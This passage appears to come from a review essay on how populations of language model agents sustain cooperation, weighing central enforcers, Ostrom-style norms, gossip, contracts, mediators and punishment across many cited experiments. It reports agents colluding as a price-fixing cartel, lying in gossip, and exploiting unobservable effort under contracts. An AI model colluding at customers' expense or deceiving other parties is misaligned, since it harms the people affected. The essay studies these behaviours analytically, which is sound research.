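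Another weakness is that the score measures how the firms divide the products, not what customers pay. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, firms often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. This lopsided division still puts 85 units of each product on the market at a price of $57.50, which is lower than when the firms compete, so a high collusion tier does not necessarily mean that customers are worse off.

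### From breaking up a cartel to protecting a commons

In this market, the firms do harm by cooperating with each other, and the enforcer breaks up that cooperation. In a fishery, the enforcer would have to make agents cooperate. Suppose the two firms have divided the market and each makes 60 units. Either could earn another $200 in the next round by selling 20 units of its rival's product. The enforcer is therefore pushing the firms towards something they are already tempted to do, whereas a fishery enforcer would have to work against the agents' temptation.

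Supporters can reply that deterrence works the same way in both cases, because the expected penalty only has to exceed the gain from misbehaving. Free-riding in the seven-agent public goods game gains an agent about 15.4 tokens a round. A fine of 16 tokens removes the incentive if the enforcer catches every free-rider, and a fine of 62 does so if it catches one in four. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that their graph could govern a shared resource if someone replaced the detectors. Violations might be easier to detect there, since exceeding a quota is clearer evidence than a production pattern that only looks like collusion.

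This reply is sound for selfish agents, but the market experiment doesn't test it. An enforcer on a lake also needs to know the right quota. If agents overfish only because they can't work out that quota themselves, announcing it may be enough.

The experiment also involved only two firms at a time. Hobbes would expect a larger group to need an enforcer more, because he thought that a multitude following their separate judgments "do not help, but hinder one another". The public goods game supports this view, because as the group grows, each member gets back less of what it contributes and has less reason to pay to punish others. But this greater need doesn't make enforcement any easier, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list markets with three or more firms, and firms that can talk to each other, among the cases still to test.

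### If the enforcer is mistaken or dishonest

The Oracle had unusually good information. It had exact data on every quantity and price, and the researchers who set its thresholds knew the firms' costs and the demand for their products. They also tested several rulebooks and picked one that worked before the final comparison. An enforcer with worse information would catch fewer offenders. Even if each fine took all of a colluding firm's profit, fines alone would no longer deter collusion once the enforcer caught the firm less than about one time in five. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might also learn to stay just below fixed thresholds.

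The design partly guards against a dishonest Controller. The rules are public, the log is permanent and the Controller can't invent a penalty, so anyone with access to the rules and the log can check its decisions. These safeguards restrain whoever applies the rules much more than whoever writes them. The researchers wrote the rules in the experiment, but when agents have many owners, it isn't obvious who should write them.

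Hardin replies to such worries that an alternative to the commons doesn't have to be perfectly just, because "injustice is preferable to total ruin". That argument is good where ruin is the alternative, as it was for most of the groups Piatti and colleagues tested, but it is much weaker for a group like the DeepSeek-V3 agents, which caught nearly all they could without any penalties. An enforcer could hardly have raised their catch, and it might have fined the wrong agent or kept some of the fish for itself.

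## The case for norms and self-governance

Ostrom replied to Hardin that few real pastures are like the one in his tragedy of the commons, which anyone can use and nobody manages. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) showed that bounded communities usually govern shared resources through their own institutions, and that many of these fisheries, forests, alpine pastures and irrigation districts have lasted for centuries. People who share a resource can usually talk to each other and change their rules, so whether they escape Hardin's tragedy varies from case to case.

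### How communities manage without a ruler

Ostrom's colleagues examined 44 groups of inshore fishers, none of them managed by a government. Thirty-three had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and the other 11 had no organisation. In Nepal, farmer-run irrigation systems tended to grow more rice, share water more evenly and stay in better repair than government-run ones, even after researchers controlled for environmental differences.

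Many things vary at once in the field, so Ostrom also ran laboratory experiments. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested promises alone, fines alone and the two together. Eight people each divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less as the group put more in. Theory predicts that self-interested players will put a total of 64 tokens in the resource, but the group would have done much better with 36. People who couldn't talk put in even more than 64. Once they could meet face to face, they agreed on lower amounts and often kept their word, although each saw only the group's total and nobody could punish cheating.

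When people could fine each other but not talk, they imposed so many fines that the cost outweighed the benefit. Groups that talked and then chose to set up their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the maximum even after subtracting the fines.

Rules imposed from outside can sustain cooperation less well than letting people talk. Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues had Colombian villagers play a similar game about time spent harvesting in a forest. Players in five villages could talk to each other, while those in five others were under a regulation that capped each player's time, with a one-in-sixteen chance of an inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding the cap. The villagers under the regulation took more from the forest than those who could talk. With inspections that rare, a penalty has to be 16 times the gain from cheating to deter a selfish player, so the experiment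 is stronger evidence against weak enforcers than against strong ones. But such rare inspections are realistic in poor rural areas.

Ostrom at first hoped to find specific rules that explained success. She gave up because the communities had 112 different rules just for what a member could take, and what worked in one place failed in another. She then looked for broader patterns that long-lasting communities shared and failed ones lacked, and called them design principles. The table lists the version she later adopted, with the part of enforcement that each principle involves.

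| Design principle | What it requires | Enforcement involved |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Keeping outsiders out |
| Fit with local conditions | Rules suit the place, and members' costs match their benefits | None |
| Collective choice | Most users can help to make and change the rules | Making rules |
| Monitoring | Users, or people accountable to them, watch both the harvest and the resource | Watching |
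| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders | Imposing penalties |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Judging |
| Recognition of rights | The government accepts that users may make their own rules | None, but an outside power has to hold back |
| Nested layers | Larger systems have several levels of governance | All of these jobs, at each level |

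Michael Cox and colleagues later checked the principles against more than 100 studies, and about two-thirds of the studies supported them.

Self-governance as Ostrom describes it includes plenty of enforcement, but she disputes that it has to come from above. In the communities that lasted, the people who monitored the harvest and penalised offenders were users themselves or answered to the users. They were also fairly lenient. Game theorists often explain cooperation by a "grim trigger", a threat to stop cooperating for good after one breach, but Ostrom and her colleagues found no community that used it. Low first penalties would suit language model agents too, because many of those that emptied the lake seem to have miscalculated, and a small fine would alert them to the mistake without ruining them.

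Ostrom thought that users sometimes fail to govern themselves. In her experiments, people who didn't know each other and couldn't communicate behaved roughly as Hardin would expect. Agents are in much the same position in the public goods game where the program reshuffles names every round and allows no chat.

### Conventions without temptation

Populations of language model agents can agree on a convention without a leader. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents played a naming game. In each interaction, the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if they didn't, both lost 50. Each agent remembered only its own last five interactions, and its prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a population. Even so, whole populations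 settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The naming game is a pure coordination problem, so it can't show that agents would sustain a norm without an enforcer when they would gain by breaking it. If everyone else has settled on M, an agent that says M gains 100 points and one that says Q loses 50, so deviating leaves it 150 points worse off. In the seven-agent public goods game, by contrast, an agent that deviates from full cooperation gains about 15 tokens.

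Some of the conventions were still fragile. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a different letter from the one the group had adopted. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to convert everyone else, depending on the model and the adopted letter.

Supporters of norms have a better argument, which *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) takes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri: norms backed by sanctions can turn a social dilemma into a coordination game. If the other members reliably take 16 tokens from any free-rider in the public goods game, contributing becomes the better choice, and the group can settle on it in much the same way that Ashery's agents settled on a letter. This only works if members do punish free-riders, which leaves the punishers worse off too. Anagnou and Salge also cite earlier work showing that punishment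 can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever its other consequences, so the resulting norm may not be a good one.

### Reputation in the donor game

A better test gives agents a reason to defect. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used the donor game, which tests indirect reciprocity, or helping someone because it makes others more likely to help you later.

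Twelve agents start with 10 units each and are prompted to finish with as many as possible. Before playing, each agent writes its strategy in one sentence. The program then pairs the agents at random and makes one of each pair the donor. The donor decides how much to give up, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors and recipients swap roles in the next round, and the game lasts 12 rounds. No two agents meet twice, so an agent can never repay the one that helped it.

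The donor sees a short record of past giving. It shows what share the recipient gave of its own resources when it was last a donor, what share the agent that received that gift had given before, and so on, up to three steps back.

After the game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, write their own strategies and join the survivors for the next game. Each generation plays its game twice, because whoever receives in the last round has an advantage. A run lasts ten generations. Everyone stays at 10 units if nobody gives, but the average reaches 30,720 if every donor gives everything, because the resources nearly double every round.

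Vallinder and Hughes ran five populations of each of three models, all now long out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations became more generous on average over the generations. GPT-4o's became slightly less generous in every run, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's often improved for a while and then crashed. One GPT-4o agent in the tenth generation opened by giving 6% of its resources and never gave more than 42%. A Claude agent from the same generation opened with 62%, then based its gifts mainly on what the recipient had last given, reducing them for recipients that had given less than 24%.

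Cooperation failed to develop in two of Claude's five runs. The first generation in those two gave 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation develops only if a population starts above some threshold of generosity, though five runs are too few to confirm this.

An agent in this game can punish a free-rider without giving up any units, simply by refusing to donate. But refusing can damage the agent's own reputation, so agents still have a reason to leave punishment to others. If donors judge each other only by their last gift, an agent that refuses a free-rider looks stingy. Giving to everyone is then safer, and free-riders benefit again. Theorists solve this with a norm of justified punishment, under which refusing someone with a bad reputation leaves your own intact. To follow that norm, a donor has to know whom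 the recipient refused. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record from three steps to one, cooperation among Claude agents increased less. That fits the theory, although an agent can also learn more from a longer record about how generous the population is in general.

In another version, a donor could also punish a recipient by spending some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's populations ended up richer on average with this option, though they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's agents punished in one encounter in seven and became much poorer. GPT-4o's agents punished in 1.65% of encounters, and their wealth changed little. Because Claude's agents punished so rarely, any benefit must have come mostly from the threat of punishment or from chance differences between runs.

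The donor game supports Ostrom's view in that no central authority could punish the agents. But the program monitored the agents for them and gave every donor accurate records for free. A population of agents with many owners could not count on having such records.

### Gossip as a substitute for a central record

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes that central record. In its donation game, a donor can give up 1 unit so that the recipient gains 5. Only those two agents see what the donor does. The recipient then posts a public message about it in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Later donors read the accumulated messages and their own memories before deciding whether to give. The messages are free text, and nothing forces agents to tell the truth. Each agent is prompted to maximise its own long-term payoff.

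Zhu and colleagues first worked out when such agents should cooperate. Suppose every donor gives only to recipients that nobody has reported for refusing. Giving costs an agent c now. In the next round the agent is a recipient, and if its reputation is intact it gains b. It should therefore give if

γ·b ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b,

where γ is the discount factor, as in the energy reserve study. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, γ has to be at least 0.2. The argument needs a game with no known last round. Nobody has a reason to give in a last round, so nobody has a reason to protect a reputation in the round before it, and cooperation unravels back to the start.

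The table shows how often donors gave when γ was 0.99 and the game had no fixed end, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

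Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models without any authority to record, judge or fine. Four of the models went from never giving to giving at least 94% of the time. The runs were short, with each agent acting as donor only four times.

The reasoning models (the top four rows) largely behaved as the theory predicts. They mostly refused to give if they knew when the game would end, even with gossip. With γ at 0.1, below the threshold, DeepSeek in reasoning mode stopped giving altogether and o4-mini nearly did, while GPT-4o mini kept giving every time. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives, and aren't inherently less cooperative as Guzman Piedrahita's results had suggested. This mostly supports the case for norms, because cooperation can rest on reputation even when agents have no good will. But cooperation may vanish when an agent has only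 one job to do and expects no future dealings.

Agents can lie when they gossip, so Zhu and colleagues added two agents that never gave, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars, because they compared the messages with their own experience. The ordinary agents also gave less to a single, silent defector the longer it stayed in the game. Cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the written gossip with a 1 or 0 and didn't say which was good.

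Agents may judge each other too leniently to sustain cooperation through reputation. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), a study of reputation in group games, finds current language models too forgiving to reliably prevent exploitation in the long run. In the gossip experiment, chat models mostly reported a refusal in neutral terms, while reasoning models mostly criticised it.

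A bad reputation is also harder to act on when agents share a resource. Agents in a donation game can refuse to help one particular agent, but crews sharing a lake can't single out a greedy crew this way. If four crews respond to a greedy fifth by fishing more, they also punish each other and deplete the fish. Gossip can still shame the greedy crew, but the others need the power to fine it or keep it off the lake if they want to do more. This is one reason Ostrom's principles include clear boundaries and graduated sanctions. Gossip is better suited to markets, where a buyer can go to another seller, and Zhu and colleagues found that it also improved results in a simulated market.

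### Voting on a norm for a shared stock

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, applied several of Ostrom's principles to a shared fish stock. Their prompts don't explain how an agent's actions lead to its payoff, so the agents have to learn this from the outcomes.

Each round, an agent chooses how hard to fish. Its catch grows with its effort and with the size of the stock. It eats a fixed amount and saves the rest. It then reads a summary of what a few other agents did and how they fared, and may give up some of its savings to punish one of them, who loses savings as well. Finally, each agent proposes a short written norm and all agents vote. The program sends the winning text to every agent for the next round, but the text isn't binding, unlike the laws in Rehm's fishery. The agents decide for themselves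 what counts as a breach.

Gupta and colleagues also built a simpler version with rule-based agents, which propose a number as the limit on each agent's catch. The group adopts the median, so if five agents propose 4, 5, 6, 8 and 30 tons, the limit is 6, and the agent that asked for 30 would have had the same effect by asking for 9. These agents also copy better-paid peers. When agent i meets agent k, it adopts k's strategy with probability

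1 / (1 + exp(−δ(Pₖ − Pᵢ))),

where P is an agent's payoff and δ sets how strongly payoffs matter. At equal payoffs the chance is one half, and it rises as k gets further ahead. Language model agents don't copy strategies in this mechanical way. They only read about how others did and draw their own conclusions.

The researchers started the language model agents with altruistic beliefs, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", selfish ones, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", or a mixture. They ran each combination ten times for up to 50 rounds. A run ended early if the fish stock collapsed or any agent starved, so a group could fail by fishing too little as well as too much.

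When fish grew back slowly, altruistic groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer than selfish ones. Smaller models overfished and collapsed early whatever their starting beliefs. When fish grew back quickly, groups of DeepSeek-R1 often reached the fiftieth round, especially from a selfish start, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30 rounds whether they began altruistic or selfish. Those two settled on cautious norms and kept them, whereas DeepSeek-R1 continued to adjust its fishing. Among the smaller models, selfish groups often did better, because altruists sometimes caught too little to live on. With plentiful fish, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival and the starting beliefs only 2%.

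Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the system for three of the models. Groups that could neither vote on a norm nor learn from each other's results lasted about 16 rounds on average. Groups that could learn but not vote lasted only about 18, apparently because agents imitated whoever had just made a big catch. Groups that could vote but not learn lasted about 27, or 38 if they started out selfish. This is good evidence that a shared rule helps even when no authority wrote it. But voting alone did little for GPT-4o, whose groups lasted about 17 rounds, so the benefit depends on the model.

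The vote may also have helped by spreading information. A shared norm for how hard to fish gives each agent a target it might not have worked out alone, as the group chat did on Piatti's lake. It is harder to tell how much the punishment added. Among the rule-based agents, cooperation collapsed faster after the researchers switched punishment off at round 15, but they report no run in which language model agents lost only the power to punish.

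## The case for contracts and mediators

The norms in the simulation by Gupta and colleagues were not binding. Supporters of contracts and mediators want agents to be able to make binding commitments, so that even an agent that maximizes only its own score does best by cooperating.

### How a commitment changes the best choice

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns an agent one more point whatever the other does, so two agents that maximise their own points both defect and get 1 each instead of 2.

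*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four mechanisms that can make cooperation rational in such games: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. None of them stops an agent from defecting or brings in points from outside the game.

In a repeated game, the same two agents keep playing and don't know which round will be the last. Suppose there is always an 80% chance of another round, so that the game lasts five rounds on average. Each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. An agent that keeps cooperating expects 5 × 2 = 10 points. One that defects from the start gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the four further rounds it can expect, for a total of 7. Cooperating earns at least as many points as defecting whenever the chance of another round is at least one half. With an 80% chance, the milder threat of copying the other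 agent's last move also works. An agent that defects once against such a partner and then goes back to cooperating expects 9.4 points, still less than 10.

Reputation extends this to agents that change partners every round, as in the donor game. The record again has to show whom a partner defected against, so that agents don't mistake justified punishment for cheating.

Suppose a mediator publishes a plan to cooperate for the agents if both delegate their moves to it, and to defect if only one does. If both delegate, each gets 2 points. If only one delegates, the other gets at most 1, because the mediator defects against it. The agent that delegated gets the same as if it had defected itself, so delegating is no riskier than defecting. But if the mediator cooperated for anyone who delegated, the other agent could stay out, defect and get 3 points.

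A contract might require whoever defects to give the other agent 2 points. It takes effect only if both agents sign. The table shows what an agent gets once both have signed.

| Agent's choice | No contract, other cooperates | No contract, other defects | Contract, other cooperates | Contract, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the contract in force, an agent earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1 point would be enough to deter defection, because an agent gains only 1 point by defecting without the contract. Each agent also has a reason to sign, since if either refuses, both play the original game and earn 1 point each.

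### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem about equilibria that covers all four mechanisms. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The theorem applies to any game with an equilibrium that is worse for every agent than some other outcome. Mutual defection, the only equilibrium of the one-round prisoner's dilemma, is an example. Each mechanism then creates a new equilibrium in which the agents receive the payoffs of the better outcome. Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round, and the reputation records must cover partners' earlier partners. The agents' threats are also credible, meaning that it would be in each agent's interest to carry them out if somebody deviated.

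Cooperation is therefore possible but not certain under each mechanism, because universal defection is still an equilibrium. If one agent is going to reject every contract and defect, the other gains nothing by signing or cooperating. The agents still have to expect each other to cooperate, as the crews on the lake do.

Non-binding communication does not guarantee cooperation, because an agent still earns more by defecting, whatever it has promised. Tewolde and colleagues leave it out for this reason, and Hobbes made the same objection to covenants that no one enforces.

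### How language models used the mechanisms

*CoopEval*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, also tests whether language models reach these equilibria. The researchers used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three other games:

- a public goods game with three players;
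- a traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each pick a price from 2 to 5 and gain by undercutting each other;
- a trust game, in which one agent decides whether to invest more money with another, which decides whether to share the returns.

Every agent was prompted to maximise its own points. The models played in every possible combination and made more than 50,000 decisions.

For mediation and contracts, the agents had to write the terms themselves. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, then voted for as many proposals as it liked. The program put the proposal with the most votes into effect, breaking ties at random. Each agent could still decline to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

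The table shows the share of the possible gain that the agents achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, which is explained below.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | Not calculated |
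| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated often. It cooperated about half the time, though it mostly free-rode in the public goods game. The recent models defected even without reasoning, so the selfishness that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues observed in reasoning models now seems more general.

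Contracts did best on average, but not in every game. In the trust game, repetition achieved 89% of the possible gain and contracts 78%. In the public goods game, repetition achieved only 33% and contracts 88%. With three players, as on the lake, an agent can't withhold cooperation from the free-rider alone.

Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators may be easier for language models to use than reputation. A contract spells out the new incentives, and with a mediator an agent mainly has to decide whether to delegate. Reputation requires an agent to read a history, predict from it and choose a response. The vote may also have helped, since one well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did.

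Reputation did surprisingly badly. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history, and showing them more of the record made the results worse. Gossip worked far better in Zhu and colleagues' donation game, perhaps because a message can contain a judgement as well as a fact, though the benefit of cooperating was also larger there and the game was more likely to continue. Tewolde notes that the agents in *CoopEval* had no way to agree on how to judge a record, so another reputation system might do better.

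Contracts can also make some agents worse off, even though everyone signs them. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each agent gets under full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's average is uncertain because its results varied widely between runs, but a contract can move points from one signatory to another as well as increase the total.

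### Selection and the case for doing without commitments

Owners are likely to replace agents that earn little. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and, at each of 1,000 steps, raised or lowered each model's share according to its earnings. They calculated these earnings from the payoffs they had already measured.

Without a mechanism, selection removed the one model that sometimes cooperated, and the agents' gain fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperated with each other earned more and spread, and the gain rose to nearly 100%.

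The result for repetition supports the case for norms and self-governance, because repetition needs no mediator or enforceable agreement, only partners that meet again and remember what happened. If owners keep switching to agents that earn more, repeated dealings might eventually work about as well as contracts.

This only covers agents that keep the same one or two partners. In a large population, agents often meet strangers, so they would have to rely on reputation, which did much worse and which the researchers could not include in the selection calculation. The calculation also covered only six models, so it can't rule out a new model that exploits cooperative agents. And until selection has taken effect, the figure is closer to 59%.

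### Who makes a contract binding

In these experiments, the simulator is the enforcer. Once agents sign a contract, it automatically adjusts their scores, so no agent can sign and then refuse the adjustment. An agent that delegates its move to the mediator also cannot secretly play a different one.

Simulated markets work the same way. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), two agents can sign a contract to deliver goods. The simulation's engine enforces the contract, and an agent that breaches it must give the other agent 6 units of utility, twice the value of one traded unit. The engine also runs the mediator, which trades for agents that delegate to it and charges no fee.

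*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. The researchers who ran that market concluded that preventing defection works better than punishing it. An agent that has delegated a trade can't cheat on it, so a mediator is a form of regimentation that agents accept voluntarily. But this only works if someone holds the goods or controls the moves.

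Contracts thus divide up the jobs of enforcement without removing any of them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) presents a contract as a way for an external authority to know what the agents agreed to, so that it can intervene correctly. On this account, agents with a contract still need an enforcer.

Supporters can reply that such an enforcer is much less powerful than Hobbes's ruler. It has authority only over agents that signed the contract, and it applies only the terms they chose. It has an advantage over an enforcer that also writes the rules, because it doesn't need to know the right quota for a lake. The crews work that out among themselves.

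The enforcer still has to be reliable. In the prisoner's dilemma, signing deters defection only if the enforcer collects the 2-point payment more than half the time. With real agents, it would also need to know who signed and have access to their money.

Contracts also need consent, which is harder to get in a large group. In *CoopEval*, a contract takes effect only if every player signs. That is easy enough with two or three players, but on a lake with hundreds of crews, a single refusal would block the agreement. If the contract bound only those who signed, a crew could refuse and catch the fish that the others left. Forcing it to sign would require the kind of central enforcer that contracts were supposed to make unnecessary.

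An enforcer of contracts may also protect a cartel. The two firms in the Cournot market could sign a contract that divides the products between them and penalizes either firm for selling the other's. Tewolde warns that agents can cooperate at other people's expense, so a neutral third party may have to refuse to enforce some contracts, in which case it no longer just carries out the signatories' wishes.

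### Contracts that cannot cover everything

Even a perfectly reliable enforcer can only apply what a contract covers. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove that because of this limit, selfish agents can fall short of the best outcome under every contract available to them. In their example, two firms' agents build software together. A contract can require both agents to contribute, but it can't require them to work hard if nobody can observe their effort.

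The proof groups together all the situations that a contract can't tell apart. The contract has to apply the same rule throughout each group, even if the best action differs from one situation to another. Huang and colleagues assume that, under every available contract, there are some situations in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium for selfish agents. The expected loss is then at least

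p_min · γ,

where p_min is the probability of the least likely situation and γ is the smallest loss in total welfare from any outcome other than the best. Both numbers are above zero, so no contract can remove the loss entirely.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the argument depends on how often the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues show that it holds if defecting leaves the same evidence as cooperating, or if the temptation to defect is greater than the largest possible penalty. The assumption fails if a contract can cover every situation. The contracts in *CoopEval* could attach a payment to every action, so the proof doesn't contradict Tewolde and colleagues' theorem.

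To test this, the researchers gave each agent in a prisoner's dilemma a second choice, between high and low effort, which the contract could not mention. With the payoffs used above, their formula gives each agent about 1.83 points if both cooperate with high effort. If one switches to low effort, it gets 2 and the other gets 1.58. If both do, each gets 1.5. The contract can penalise defection but not low effort, so an agent that expects its partner to choose high effort still gains by choosing low effort.

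Five models played this game under three sets of instructions. Selfish agents were told to maximise their own payoff, prosocial agents were told to maximise the group's, and the rest were given neither instruction. Some pairs had no contract, some negotiated a contract that nobody enforced, and some negotiated a contract that another model translated into code and the program then enforced. The table shows how often pairs reached the best joint outcome.

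| Instructions | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| Neither | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Prosocial | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Enforcement helped selfish agents, who cooperated about 82% of the time, but they often exploited a gap in the contract by putting in little effort. In the simpler game without hidden effort, enforced contracts came within 16 percentage points of the best outcome, a difference that could be due to chance.

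The measure overstates the loss because it counts anything short of the best outcome as a failure. In the example above, a pair with one slacker loses only 0.08 of a possible 3.67 points. Selfish agents with an enforced contract earned 63% of the payoff that prosocial agents earned without one.

Agents with neither instruction did about as well with an unenforced contract as with an enforced one. They may have kept the unenforced contract because they were told to, since a sample prompt includes the line "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms". The result may therefore not count against Hobbes's view that agreements need an enforcer. In a smaller test with Grok-4.1-Fast, the researchers kept the contract the same and changed only whether the prompt described it as enforced. In the games without hidden effort, violations rose from 4% to 27% when the prompt described the contract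 as unenforced.

### Contracts that are too cautious

Huang and colleagues also ran 900 simulations of the fishery in which a majority of the five agents could adopt a contract each month. In half, the remaining fish doubled as usual, and in the other half they multiplied by 1.5 or 2.5 at random. When the fish always doubled, unenforced contracts raised the group's total catch over the year by about 32 tons compared with having no contract, while enforced contracts lowered it by about 28 tons.

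The proof doesn't explain that loss, because a contract for this lake could have specified 10 tons per crew. The agents wrote limits that were far too low, and the program applied them strictly. One group running on GPT-4o capped each crew at 1.5 tons a month until the stock recovered to 75 tons, and imposed a two-month fishing ban on anyone who exceeded the cap. When a contract was clearly inefficient, the agents renegotiated it in only about 12% of rounds.

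This weakens the argument that agents know better than an outside enforcer which rules they need. A binding contract protects a group from broken promises, but it also binds the group to any bad terms it agreed to. The contracts in *CoopEval* avoided this problem partly because the games had a few fixed actions and the prompt listed every payoff. Agents may also find it harder to write good terms when their positions differ. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* reports poor performance in unequal bargaining tasks, and most models in *CoopEval* had trouble designing contracts for the trust game, where the two players have different roles.

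### Agents that value each other's payoffs

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to build agents that care about the group. Such an agent maximises

own payoff + λ × total payoff of the group,

where λ is zero for a selfish agent and higher for a more prosocial one. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting gains an agent 1 point but costs the group 1 point, so an agent cooperates whenever λ is above 1. It needs no contract to do so, and it has a reason to work hard even when nobody can see its effort.

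In the fishery, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and made the fish last about four months longer, averaged over all the contract conditions. This was a much larger improvement than any contract brought. However, the prosocial prompt told each agent that it would receive the whole group's catch as its reward, which largely removes the dilemma, as giving the fishery a single owner would.

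Agents with different owners won't necessarily receive such a prompt. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from how the models played without special instructions and found it was close to zero for all five models except GPT-4o. They concede that a single selfish agent can make a prosocial group collapse and still do better than its other members, which gives an owner a reason to deploy one. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code before agreeing to work together, but the group would still need a way to keep out agents that failed the inspection.

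## Whether agents punish free-riders, and whether it helps

Supporters of self-governance and of a central enforcer agree that free-riders need sanctions, but disagree about whether ordinary members will impose them or become second-order free-riders, who leave the punishing to others.

Most experiments on this question use costly punishment, which *Internal vs. External* (2026) defines as voluntarily bearing a cost to reduce another agent's payoff. Spending one token usually removes three from the punished agent. In the seven-agent public goods game, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by free-riding. If each of the other six spends one token on punishing it, the free-rider loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. If only five do, it loses 15 and still comes out about 0.4 tokens ahead.

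### What people do

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed that people will pay to punish free-riders and that contributions rise as a result. In the standard game, four people play for ten rounds. Each gets 20 tokens a round and can contribute some to a shared pot, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. Without punishment, people contribute about half their tokens at first and then less and less. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that people contribute about 3 tokens in the last round without punishment and about 15 with it.

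Özgür Gürerk and colleagues let people choose in each round between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Many avoided the group with sanctions at first, but about 93% had joined it by the final rounds. Its members punished more often than they rewarded.

Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues found that some participants, often free-riders who want to retaliate, punish those who contribute. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) reports that this "antisocial punishment" was widespread across sixteen groups of participants.

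Punishment can raise contributions and still leave a group worse off, because it takes tokens from both the punisher and the punished. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, 2025) tested 7,100 people in 360 versions of a public goods game. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on payoffs ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss, depending on features such as the length of the game and whether people could talk.

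### A free choice between two groups

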